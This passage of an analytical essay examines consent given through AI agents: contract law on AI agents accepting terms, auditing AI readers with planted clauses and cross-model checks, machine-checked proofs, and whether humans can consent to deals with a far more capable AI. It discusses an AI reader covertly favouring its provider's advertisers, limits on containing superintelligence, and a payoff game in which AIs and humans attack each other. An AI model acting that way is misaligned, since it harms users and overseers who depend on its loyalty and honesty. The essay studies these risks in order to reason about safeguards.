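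Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, explains that the law treats such a program as an extension of its user, just as a slip of the pen binds the writer. So if the woman tells an AI reader to accept terms for her, a court will probably hold her to them. The Chicago driver escaped Uber's terms, but he had given his password to Uber's representative, whereas she chose her helper herself.

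The 1999 act's rule about mistakes may not help her. It lets an individual undo an error she makes while dealing with another party's electronic agent, if that agent gave her no chance to correct it. The drafters had in mind a shopper who types 100 instead of 10. The rule does not clearly cover an error made by the shopper's own program.

The most important recent case concerns who acts when an AI agent visits a website. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes how Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose browser includes an assistant that shops in users' Amazon accounts at their direction. Amazon complained that the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent and that its use violated Amazon's terms. In March 2026 a district court barred the assistant from the accounts, reasoning that Amazon had not authorized it, even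 though the users had.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on August 4. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the court called the assistant "a tool, not a person" and held that the users were the ones accessing Amazon's computers. The decision interprets anti-hacking laws, and the court expressly declined to create general rules for AI agents. It does not settle whether an agent's click forms a contract. Still, its reasoning makes it harder for a user to claim that only the program agreed to the terms.

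The court also noted that Amazon may still regulate its users' access through its terms of service. A website's terms could therefore ban AI agents, and a user whose agent accepted those terms would breach them immediately. Eric Goldman, the law professor who runs the blog where McCarthy's article appeared, warns that people could expose themselves to legal claims without realizing it.

Some organizations are trying to keep better records of what AI agents agree to. On June 24, 2026, the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a private dispute resolution provider, launched the Legal Context Protocol with the technology company Integra Ledger. The AAA's announcement, *AAA and industry leaders launch legal protocol for agentic commerce* (2026), describes the protocol as an open standard that makes terms, consent and dispute resolution "discoverable and verifiable" when AI agents make deals.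 According to The Paypers, the protocol's backers say that agreements between agents today typically lack verifiable terms, a defined jurisdiction and a clear route to a remedy.

A reliable record would help a user prove which version of the terms her agent accepted, but, like a log of clicks, it would not show that she understood or wanted them. The AAA charges fees for arbitrations, so it has a financial interest in how agents' disputes get resolved.

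India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 takes a different approach. It provides for consent managers, registered companies through which people can give, review and withdraw consent to the use of their data. A consent manager is accountable to the individual, and rules issued in 2025 require it to act as a fiduciary, putting her interests first, and to avoid conflicts of interest with the companies that want her data. But she still makes each decision herself, and the consent manager passes it on.

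### Whether automated consent is still consent

Whether the woman has also given moral permission is a separate question. According to the IEEE Computer Society's summary, *AI and the Ethics of Automating Consent* (Jones et al., 2018) examines whether consent remains "morally transformative" when software delivers the notice or makes the choice. It concludes that automation may improve on take-it-or-leave-it consent, but that the goal should be a continuing partnership in which people keep consenting as circumstances change.

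Lundgren and Andreotta (2024), in *Automated informed consent*, are more optimistic about delegation. They argue that software could feasibly handle consent for its users, but they want several ethical problems addressed first.

People already delegate consent to lawyers. A client who tells her lawyer to settle for anything above $50,000 has no moral complaint when he accepts $60,000 on ordinary terms, even if she never reads the agreement. So a person can validly consent through someone else without understanding every term. The arrangement works because the client sets the goal and the limits, and the lawyer must be loyal to her and consult her about important decisions. He can lose his license if he betrays her.

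A health care proxy is a less useful comparison because the proxy makes medical decisions for a patient nobody can ask, and so tries to choose what she would have wanted. The woman with the weather app is awake and competent, so an AI reader that is unsure what she wants can ask her.

What a person permits through an AI reader depends on her instructions, because consent covers an act only under some description of it. If she tells it to accept terms that let an app use her location for forecasts but not sell it, she knows what kind of act she is permitting, and every acceptance within those limits seems to be hers. If she tells it to accept whatever most people accept, she has specified almost nothing, since most people accept terms they haven't read. If she tells it to accept whatever is good for her, it is like agreeing to a surprise, and how much she permits depends on what she knows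 about the worst that could happen.

If the AI reader misses a clause and accepts the sale of her location data against her instructions, she may be legally bound, but she has not given permission. The company may be excused, like the doctor in the vaccination case, if it had good reason to think she had given permission, but not if it wrote the clause so that AI readers would miss it.

Software that refuses on a person's behalf is much easier to justify than software that accepts, because a refusal has moral force even when it is uninformed. Some browsers can already send a signal called Global Privacy Control, which tells every website not to sell the user's data. California requires companies to honor it. If the signal blocks something she would have allowed, she can usually allow it later, but she can't recall data that a company has already sold.

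Delegation can also improve on what a person could do alone. Most people never reread a policy to see what has changed, but an AI can compare every new version with the old one and withdraw its user's consent if, for example, the company starts selling location records. This is close to the continual consent that Jones and co-authors recommend.

### Who the AI reader works for

An AI reader has its own terms. The AI Accountability Lab's *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) examines the terms of six generative-AI services under EU consumer law and finds failures of good faith, transparency and balance. A larger study, *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, finds some surprisingly user-friendly terms but calls the overall results troubling, because terms for these services can shift legal risks and eliminate whole categories of lawsuit. The woman would have to accept the AI reader's terms without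 reading them before it could read any others for her. She could ask it to explain its own terms, but then she would be relying on it before she had any reason to.

This regress is less serious than it looks, because she would have to read one contract instead of the 1,462 policies a year in McDonald and Cranor's estimate. Half an hour is a reasonable amount of time to spend on that. She could also ask a rival company's model to read the contract.

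Judging the AI reader's loyalty is harder. Its provider might take commissions from sellers, show advertising or own some of the apps whose terms it reads. Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* (October 2026) calls agents "a dream scenario for surveillance pricing", in which a seller sets each customer's price based on what it knows about them. Suppose a customer tells her agent she would pay up to $400 for a weekend away, and a hotel would accept $250. If the hotel learns her limit, she could overpay by $150 without knowing it.

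If an AI reader favors its provider's advertisers, the user will find that very hard to detect. An AI that misses harmful terms only in those advertisers' contracts looks the same to her as one that misses 5 percent of harmful terms at random. Checking its citations against the original text helps, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can increase people's trust even when they give weak support.

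A user could have one AI check another. *Terminators* (2025) describes a system in which one agent extracts terms from a document and quotes the source of each, and a second agent checks whether the source supports it. This should catch many invented terms and misquotations. But a checker that looks only at the extracted terms won't detect a clause that the first agent left out, and different models may miss the same errors.

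The test in *Generative Gap Filling* shows how much they can share. If six models each had a 13 percent chance of being wrong and their errors were unrelated, the chance that all six would miss the same contract would be

0.13⁶ ≈ 0.000005, or about one in 200,000.

All six models missed the same five contracts out of 119. Consulting five more models helps much less than it seems to if they are all likely to fail on the same contracts.

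### Trusting a track record

A defender of delegation can reply that people often trust experts they cannot check. A patient cannot evaluate an anesthetist's decisions, but she can reasonably rely on the hospital's record of earlier patients' outcomes. Similarly, if an AI that reads terms has served millions of people well, a user may not need to understand how it works or verify its summaries.

This is a good reply where there is a reliable record of outcomes. Hospitals can count deaths, but the harm from a missed clause about selling data is hard to trace. Millions of satisfied users are therefore weak evidence that an AI reader works well, because they would be just as satisfied if it had missed something.

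Independent testers could create a better record by planting harmful clauses in realistic contracts, much as Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch planted the first-born child, and counting how many the AI reader catches. If it misses none of n planted clauses, the testers can be 95 percent confident that its true rate of misses, p, is below the value at which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If an AI catches all 300 clauses planted in test contracts, its miss rate is probably below 1 percent. To check whether the AI favors its provider's business partners over the user, testers could plant some of the clauses in contracts that appear to come from those partners and compare the miss rate with that for other contracts.

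A good score applies only to the kinds of contract the testers used, and sellers will look for wording that the tests did not include. Providers also update their models, so someone has to repeat the tests. The miss rate measures how often a user's AI reader fails, but not how much a failure could harm her. She could sensibly let a reader with a 1 percent miss rate accept the terms of free apps and still approve her mortgage herself.

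## Checking a promise without understanding it

A good track record would give the woman with the weather app some reason to trust an AI reader, but a proof would give her a better one. Suppose the app's maker could prove that the app never sends out her exact location, and a simple program could check the proof. She could trust that promise without following the code or the proof. People can check something without understanding it, and vice versa. Mathematicians have accepted a proof that hardly anyone can follow, while investors can read a whole contract and still not know whether it cheats them.

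### A proof that machines checked

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about a function that encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. According to the hypothesis, the function equals zero only at certain known points and at points whose real part is exactly 1/2. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs so that a computer can check each step.

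There was no human-readable paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports Alpöge's explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein is preparing a guide to the argument. His *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a 265-page draft that still depends on thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which the draft proves outright.

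Lean's users nevertheless certified the proof the next day. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this by applying fixed rules to each step, much as a clerk can check a long column of additions without knowing what the figures are for.

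The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons for accepting the proof:

1. Experts had carefully vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

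Machines did almost all of this, but people had to read the statement and judge whether it means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on the Xena blog, shows how that judgment can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard writes a version in Lean that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No valid proof of that version exists, so people would discover the mistake. A mistake that made a famous theorem easier to prove would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept the proof.

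The amount a person has to read also varies widely. Mathlib already defines the function in the Riemann hypothesis, so its formal statement is short. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture relied on more than 10,000 lines of additional code when Buzzard wrote.

On November 25, Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a version of the Riemann proof that is about 76,000 lines long, more than 200 times shorter than the original. Rubinstein found that its theorems are identical to the originals and that all six checkers he ran accepted it. The part that a person needs to understand to rely on the proof had not changed.

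Relying on a checker still requires trust, and checkers can be wrong. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. Both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker, accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the disproof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in the kernel and one in a week-old version of nanoda. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a skeptic's blog post, compares the second checker to a spare car that breaks down along with the first. The blogger knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed.

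Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, replied that independent checking still works, because it took two separate bugs to defeat it. By November there was a better answer, because con-leche, one of the programs that checked the Riemann proof, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, assuming that set theory is consistent. The case for trusting these checkers is now very strong, and people can appreciate it without understanding the 17 million lines.

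### Disclosed terms that nobody can check

Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012) describe almost the reverse situation in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*. They study collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which pay investors out of a pool of loans and played a central part in the 2007–2009 financial crisis. In their model, buyers can see exactly what every pool contains but cannot tell whether the seller has arranged the pools to cheat them.

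An example with invented numbers shows how the trick works. A bank has 100,000 loans in 1,000 groups of 100. A group might be mortgages from one state to borrowers with similar credit scores. The bank divides the loans into 1,000 pools of 100, with at most one loan from any group in each pool. A pool pays its buyer $1 million unless more than 65 of its loans default. Ordinary loans each have an independent 50% chance of defaulting. But in 100 of the groups, every loan will default, and only the bank knows which groups.

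An honest bank spreads the bad loans evenly, so each pool gets 10. A dishonest bank puts 20 bad loans into each of 100 pools and divides the rest among the other 900.

| Pool | Bad loans | Average defaults | Chance that the pool pays nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any pool from the honest bank | 10 | 55 | 1.3% |
| Trapped pool from the dishonest bank | 20 | 60 | 11% |
| Other pool from the dishonest bank | About 9 | 54 | 1.0% |

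Buyers who assume the bank is honest expect about 13 of the 1,000 pools to fail. The dishonest arrangement raises the number to about 20, so the buyers together overpay by roughly $7 million. Buyers of the trapped pools lose more than that, because the other pools become slightly safer.

To find the trap, a buyer could guess which 100 groups are bad and count how many of their loans are in each pool. A computer can test one guess almost instantly, but there are about 6 × 10¹³⁹ possible guesses. Looking for groups that appear together too often doesn't help much either, because two bad groups share about 11 pools and two ordinary groups share about 10, while the count typically varies by about 3 by chance.

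A buyer with unlimited computing power could try every guess and rule out a trap, even without learning which groups were bad. For that buyer, pooling works as economists expected and greatly reduces the harm from the seller's private knowledge. But Arora and colleagues found that for buyers with realistic computing power, pooling can cost more than buying the loans directly. They do not show that any bank set such a trap, and they note that historical data might not reveal one.

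The bank does hide which groups are bad. A law could require banks to disclose this, and probably should where a bank has clear evidence. But a bank may have only a well-founded hunch, which is hard for a regulator to prove. The disclosed list of loans is enough, in principle, to expose the trap, so the result is still a serious problem for the view that full disclosure of the terms lets buyers protect themselves.

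### The hardness assumption after October 2026

The claim that buyers cannot find the trap depends on an assumption about "planted dense subgraphs". Imagine a diagram with a dot for each pool and each group, and a line between them when the pool contains a loan from the group. A trap is a set of pools and groups with unusually many lines between them. There are M pools and N groups, and each pool has D lines. A program receives a diagram made in one of two ways:

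- Random: each pool gets lines to D randomly chosen groups.
- Planted: someone picks 2n groups and m pools at random. Each of the m pools gets d lines to the chosen groups and D − d lines to groups picked at random from all N. Every other pool gets D random lines.

Arora and colleagues assume that, for every ε > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish the two with advantage ε, as long as some δ > 0 satisfies all of these conditions:

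- N = o(MD)
- (md²/n)² = o(MD²/N)
- n = Ω(N^(0.5+δ)) and m = Ω(M^(0.5+δ))
- d = Õ(√D)

An algorithm is polynomial-time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the diagram's size. Its advantage is the difference between its chances of answering "planted" for the two kinds of diagram. The symbol o means "grows more slowly than", Ω means "grows at least in proportion to", and Õ means "grows at most in proportion to, ignoring logarithms".

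These conditions describe very large markets, so they don't strictly apply to the example above. The example also fails the second condition, which requires the left side to be much smaller than the right. With m = 100, d = 10 and n = 50, the left side is 40,000 and the right side is 10,000. Better statistics than counting pairs might therefore expose the trap, but a seller in a larger market could plant one that is harder to detect.

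Several beliefs about hard problems were overturned in October 2026, which raises the question of whether this one still holds. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, under which solving the logic problem 3-SAT with n variables takes time 2^(cn) for some positive constant c. OpenAI's algorithm takes roughly 2^(n log log n/√log n) time, which is less than exponential but far more than polynomial.

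The assumption about planted subgraphs does not depend on the exponential time hypothesis, and it rules out only polynomial-time algorithms, so the refutation does not disprove it. But the assumption has lost some supporting evidence. In 2017 Pasin Manurangsi used the hypothesis to prove that finding even roughly the densest part of a graph is hard in the worst case. His proof no longer establishes this, though it may still be true, since according to the same post, the failure of a hypothesis doesn't make its implications false.

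Most of the remaining evidence comes from a related puzzle, planted clique, in which someone hides a set of k mutually connected dots in a random graph of n dots. According to *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026), decades of effort have produced no polynomial-time algorithm that finds cliques much smaller than √n. *Recovery of Planted Subgraphs* (2026) cites proofs that planted dense subgraphs are at least as hard to find as planted cliques in certain ranges, though not necessarily the ones Arora and colleagues need. Researchers still relied on the clique assumption in October, for example in *Constant-Factor Local Approximation for Bipartite Densest Subgraph* (2026).

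The evidence for the assumption is mixed. Some of it comes from showing that low-degree polynomials, a broad class of methods, fail on these puzzles, but *Rigorous Low-Degree Implications for Planted Subgraph Detection* (2026) cites a 2026 paper titled *The polynomial-time low-degree conjecture is false*. The assumption would also fail if P equaled NP, which Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) still listed as an open question on December 3. The assumption remains an unproved conjecture, and the events of October are a reason not to be too confident that it will last.

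### What this means for contracts

In the Riemann case, the party making the claim also supplied a proof that others could check mechanically. The CDO seller supplies only a list of loans and leaves buyers to search it for traps. Even an honest seller would struggle to do better, because nobody knows a short way to prove that a portfolio contains no trap, although anyone who finds one can prove it exists by pointing to the pools.

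The parties can sometimes avoid this problem by changing the contract. If a public lottery assigned loans to pools after the bank had fixed the list, buyers would only have to check that the lottery was fair. Arora and colleagues also found ways to make tamper-proof derivatives in their simple setting. So when terms are too hard to check, it makes more sense to ask the drafter for terms that are easier to check than to ask customers to read more carefully.

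Computer scientists have a way to do this with software. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), George Necula proposed that a program's author should attach a proof that the program obeys safety rules chosen by the recipient. The author does the hard work of constructing the proof, and the recipient's computer checks it before running the program.

A person can validly consent to a deal with this kind of guarantee while knowing little about how it works. If a payment service guarantees that it will take no more than $200 from the woman's account, the guarantee caps her loss just as a prepaid card would. It makes no difference to her whether the service keeps its promise with simple code or 17 million lines. But the guarantee can substitute for understanding how the service works only if she understands what is guaranteed, it covers what matters to her, and it holds in the real world as well as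 in a model.

#### She has to understand the property

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee for publishing statistics about people. In its basic form, including one person's data can multiply the probability of any published result by at most e^ε. A company could correctly prove that its system achieves ε = 8. Yet e⁸ is about 2,981, so including a customer's data could make a result that reveals something about her almost 3,000 times as likely. With ε = 0.1, the increase is at most about 11 percent. Few customers could tell a strong guarantee from a nearly worthless one by looking at ε, but many could understand "including your data changes the chance of any result by at most 11 percent".

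Someone also has to check that the plain sentence and the formal property match. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that OpenAI's Lean proof of a result about fluid equations does not correspond to the written proof it was supposed to verify. The paper also shows that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, which rules out a perfect automatic translator. An expert can still check one short promise, and a standard library of vetted promises, like Mathlib's vetted statements, would let many companies and customers share the cost of that expert.

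#### It has to cover what matters

A valid proof may establish less than people think. In October 2026, OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code, and Xena reports that in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary in the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but someone who knew only that the paper came with checked code could easily have been misled.

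A weather app could mislead its users in the same way. Suppose its maker proves that the app never transmits GPS coordinates, but the app sends a list of nearby Wi-Fi networks. Anyone with a map of those networks can work out where the phone is. The guarantee is true and the woman understands it, but it doesn't stop others from learning where she goes, which is what she cared about.

Guarantees can also be too narrow because they cover one transaction at a time. If a company publishes 100 sets of statistics, each with ε = 0.1, the basic rule for combining them gives ε = 10. The overall limit is then a factor of about 22,000, even though each release meets the strict standard. For the same reason, a cap of $200 per purchase is a poor substitute for a cap on an agent's total spending.

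#### It has to be true of the world

The honest bank in the CDO example could prove that each pool has a 1.3 percent chance of failing. The proof assumes that ordinary loans default half the time, independently. If a recession raised that rate from 50 to 60 percent, the chance of failure would rise to about 37 percent. Hundreds of pools would fail together, even though the proof contained no mistake and the bank hadn't rigged the pools. Arora and colleagues cite research finding that CDO prices are extremely sensitive to small errors in such assumptions.

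The Riemann hypothesis largely escapes this problem because it is about numbers, which are not affected by events such as recessions. But the checkers still have to run on physical computers. De Moura (2026) warns in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that con-leche could still fail because of bugs in the software used to build and run it. Its makers therefore wrote a second version, in another programming language, that is unlikely to share those bugs.

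A proof about an app's published code does not apply if the phone runs different code, and a proof that the app deletes a user's records does not cover a copy an employee made last week. Where either could happen, the user needs inspections and compensation as well as a proof.

### Harms nobody thought to exclude

A critic could still object that a guarantee rules out only the harms somebody thought of. Suppose the weather app proves that it never shares her location, contacts or messages. Years later, someone learns to detect early signs of a neurological disease from the rhythm of her typing, which the app has been recording all along. She had thought the guarantee covered everything that mattered, but neither she nor the company could have known to include this. It is not obvious how anyone could check that a list of harms is complete.

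Lean accepted the false Collatz disproof for a similar reason, because its programmers had left out a check. But people were bound to examine such a sensational claim, and within three days someone had reduced the disproof to a proof of a contradiction. By contrast, a harm outside a contract's guarantee may attract no attention.

The best reply is to limit what the other party can do instead of listing what it must not do. If the app may send only the name of the nearest town once an hour, it cannot send her typing rhythm, whether or not anyone foresaw the danger. Even this would give the company 8,760 town names a year, which could reveal regular trips to a town with a cancer hospital. A better design would download the forecast for the whole country and pick out her town on the phone. The maker could then guarantee that no information about her leaves the device. That would prevent any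 harm that depends on the company having her data, including harms that nobody has imagined.

This works well for a weather app because the app needs so little from her. An AI agent that books her travel has to send messages, reveal her travel dates and spend money, and every useful permission gives it another way to cause harm. Narrow limits would make it safer but might make it useless. She cannot list everything she would object to, so nobody can guarantee that the agent will avoid all of it.

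A guarantee reduces how much a person has to understand, but only for the outcomes it rules out. It is not evidence that she accepted the other outcomes, and a company should not be able to treat it as a waiver of claims over harms that neither side foresaw. If the company, or an AI system it runs, did foresee a harm, her complaint is even stronger, though she may be unable to make it because she has no concept of the harm.

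## Whether humans can consent to deals with far more capable AI

Suppose an AI far more capable than any person or institution offers a coastal city a cure for dementia. In return, it wants a perpetual lease of ten square kilometers of city-owned sea floor. It says it has a use for the site but cannot explain that use to humans. Of the city's million residents, 10,000 have dementia, and doctors have tested the cure and found that it works.

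An AI could spoil such a deal by threatening the city, manipulating residents into agreeing, or breaking its promises. Even if it did none of these things, it would know what the deal involves, while nobody in the city could find out, however patient and honest their teacher.

### Applying the conditions for consent

Doctors judge a patient's capacity one decision at a time, usually by asking whether she can understand the information relevant to that decision. Suppose an AI is seeking a lease from a city, and none of the residents can understand its plans. By the doctors' test, no resident has the capacity to decide about those plans. When a patient lacks capacity, someone who understands more normally decides for her, but here only the AI understands more, and it has a stake in the outcome. It makes more sense to treat the residents as competent adults who cannot learn one important thing.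 They can still refuse the offer or limit what they give.

An AI's offer to trade a cure for dementia for a city's sea floor seems voluntary by the usual standard, because a city that refuses is no worse off than before. Families of dementia patients will find it very hard to refuse, but a cancer patient's consent to an operation is valid even when the operation is her only hope. The city should still ask what else the AI would accept. If the AI would trade the cure for a supply of electricity, residents need to know that before they give up the sea floor.

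It is less clear whether residents know what they are permitting. They know what a lease is, and a landlord can validly rent out an apartment without asking what the tenant will do there. But she has a good idea of what tenants do, and an apartment limits the possibilities.

Around 1900, when miners in eastern Kentucky dug tunnels, many landowners there sold the coal under their farms through broadly worded deeds. Decades later, companies holding those deeds stripped away the surface to reach the coal, and the state's highest court let them. In 1988 voters amended the state constitution so that such a deed allows only the methods commonly known in the area when the parties signed it, unless clear evidence shows they intended otherwise. This seems to match what the landowners had agreed to. But if the same rule applied to the sea floor, the AI would get almost nothing, because it wants the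 site for a use that nobody in the city could have known about.

### What "cannot explain" might mean

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, distinguishes opacity from incomprehensibility. Reasoning is opaque when people lack access to it or the tools to interpret it, and incomprehensible when they could not follow it even with full access. For example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, although its developer kept the method secret. COMPAS is opaque but not incomprehensible, because it is a simple statistical model that people could follow if they saw it.

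On most views, the residents' consent is invalid if the AI is hiding a use it could explain. But if the residents could not understand any explanation of the use, the AI is not withholding anything it could tell them.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that no one will ever be able to explain some decisions of a superintelligent system. A useful explanation has to be simpler than the whole model that produced the decision, yet keep everything relevant to it, and this may be impossible for a complicated enough decision. The system might then be unable to explain its decision because any explanation short enough for people to follow would leave out something important.

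An honest AI that could not convey the site's purpose could still describe the equipment, the noise, the waste and the effects on fishing. The city might care far more about those effects than about the purpose. Since the residents cannot judge for themselves whether a fuller explanation is possible, they could also ask other AIs.

### Changing the stakes and the chance to back out

People can agree to a surprise if they know the limits of what it could do to them, and the same applies to the lease. The terms and what the AI discloses vary across the table.

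| Version of the offer | What the city knows | Is its consent valid? |
|---|---|---|
| One hectare for a year, after which the AI restores the site | Roughly the most it could lose | Probably |
| The whole site forever, with a reliable guarantee that nothing outside it will change | The limits of the effects, but not the use | Probably, for what happens inside the site |
| The whole site forever, and the AI admits that it cannot describe the effects either | Neither the use nor the possible loss | No |
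| The whole site forever, and the AI hides a harm it could describe | Less than the AI could have told it | No |
| The whole site forever, and the AI warns of a harm for which people have no concept | That something bad may happen | Only if the AI can convey how bad and how likely it is |

The AI might still be able to convey how bad the harm in the last row is by comparing it to a loss the residents understand. It might say, "There is a 2 percent chance of this harm, and you would mind it about as much as losing your fishing fleet." That might be enough to meet Dougherty's conditions, but the residents would be relying entirely on the AI for the comparison.

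Invented figures show how much a right to cancel could matter. Suppose the cure is worth $10 billion to the city and the worst outcome would cost it $200 billion. The city would gain on average only if the chance of the worst outcome were below 5 percent. If it could cancel in time to limit the damage to $2 billion, it would gain even if that damage were certain.

But canceling protects the city only from harms that somebody notices. The residents would see dead fish but might not recognize a harm they have no concept of, and would then keep renewing a lease that was hurting them.

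### Options that no human concept fits

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that a superintelligent AI would probably have options that people could not have thought of. Nobody can give an example of such an option, so he imagines ants directing humans and writes short memoirs by those humans. His subject is alignment, or getting an AI to act as people want, but the memoirs also raise the problem of consent.

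In one memoir, humans may take only actions that ants can recognize. When a fungus strikes, humans steer infected ants away from the colony, but they may not make an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse. In another, humans can act as they like and get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them next to ant colonies to spear them. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterward.

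The city faces the same dilemma. If it permits only what residents understand, it may miss something as valuable as the antifungal, but if it permits more, it may agree to something as harmful to it as an anteater farm would be to the ants. The city's situation is somewhat easier than the ants' because residents fully understand the benefit of the sea-floor offer and are unclear only about what they would give up for it.

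The city could try to list what the AI must leave alone, such as the harbor, the fisheries and the drinking water. Conitzer has a memoir about this too, in which humans treat the Ant Hill as sacred. They leave it exactly as it is and fill Mars with laboratories devoted to protecting it, while the ants do not know that other planets exist. He doubts that anyone could neatly separate what is open to change from what is not. Protecting the hill also keeps the ants from living on other planets in slightly different hills, which they might have liked.

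Unlike ants, people know there are things they cannot understand and can plan for that, for example by asking for a one-year trial. Terms such as "harm", "money" and "put it back as it was" cover many events that nobody has imagined. They won't capture everything, but they let a city set conditions that an ant colony could not.

Conitzer also considers whether the gap might be much smaller than the one between ants and humans. An AI might understand every subject at a level that a very talented person could barely reach in one subject after a lifetime of study. People could then still contribute usefully to decisions, with a lot of effort and help. He doubts AI will stop there, partly because humans appeared so recently that they are unlikely to be near the limit of possible intelligence. He finds it more realistic that an AI could be vastly superior in some respects and inferior in others.

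If the gap is that small, the AI's claim that it cannot explain the plan means only that it cannot explain it quickly. The city could appoint 200 scientists to study the plan for ten years and explain it, much as Rubinstein is preparing a guide to the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The residents would then have representatives who understood the deal. But if the city insisted on understanding the plan before agreeing, most of its current dementia patients would probably die before the scientists finished.

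### From unpredictability to invalid consent

Yampolskiy thinks that nobody can consent to the creation of superintelligence. In an interview for The Diary Of A CEO, *These Are The Only 5 Jobs That Will Remain In 2030* (2025), he argued that people can consent to an experiment only if they understand what they are consenting to. He concluded that nobody could ethically run the experiment of building a superintelligent system, because nobody can explain or predict one.

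His case for unpredictability is a short proof by contradiction. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Suppose a person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence.
2. She could then make the same decisions herself, so she would be as smart as it is.
3. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.
4. So nobody can accurately predict all its decisions.

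The conclusion rules out predicting every action of a smarter system, but people may still be able to predict some of its actions, or the result. The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, did not know which moves it would make, but they could predict that it would try to win. Yampolskiy accepts this, and also that people can make better-than-random statistical predictions about a smarter system.

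Being unable to predict the other party's actions doesn't by itself make consent invalid. A patient can't predict every decision her surgeon will make during an operation, because she would have to be about as skilled as the surgeon. She can still consent because she knows the operation's purpose and roughly what could go wrong.

Yampolskiy's conclusion also requires the premise that nobody can put a limit on the harm. He gives some support for it in The Great Simplification (2026), a podcast interview. The developers of a program that schedules flights can test for foreseeable mistakes, such as a departure after the date when the traveler needs to arrive. If a system is inventing new physics, its developers do not know what to test for. *Unpredictability of AI* also quotes the observation that people in the tenth century could not have contained people from the twentieth, although the two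 groups were biologically the same.

The argument is strong given this premise, because someone who knows nothing about the worst outcome cannot tell what she is risking. But the premise fits an AI with free access to the world much better than a narrow deal that limits what the AI may do. People can rule out some outcomes without predicting any of the AI's actions. For instance, if the equipment on the sea floor can draw only ten megawatts, its heat can barely warm the surrounding ocean, whatever the equipment is for. A power limit would not stop the AI from releasing an organism that reproduces, so the city would need other limits as well.

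In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Dangers of Superintelligent AI*, Yampolskiy also compares advanced AI with ordinary software, where people click "I agree" although nobody knows what they are agreeing to. He contrasts this with cars and drugs, whose makers have to show that their products are safe. That seems a good rule for the sea-floor lease, even if his argument about consent goes too far. The AI should have to show that the lease is safe, since the residents cannot show that it is dangerous.

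### Many small trades

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) are much more hopeful about deals with AI. They propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs such as deliberate damage. Corporations already have these rights, even though their goals often differ from their customers'. Under current law, an AI cannot make an enforceable contract and its owner can take whatever it earns, so the AI in the example could not hold the lease in its own name.

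Their argument begins with a conflict in which humans and AIs can each attack or leave the other alone. The numbers are illustrative payoffs.

| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans leave AIs alone | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would have got if neither attacked. A peace treaty would not prevent this, because if either side destroyed the other, no court would be left to enforce it.

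Courts can enforce small trades, though. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 trades each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, people give an AI computing power to use as it likes, and the AI gives them a cure for a deadly cancer.

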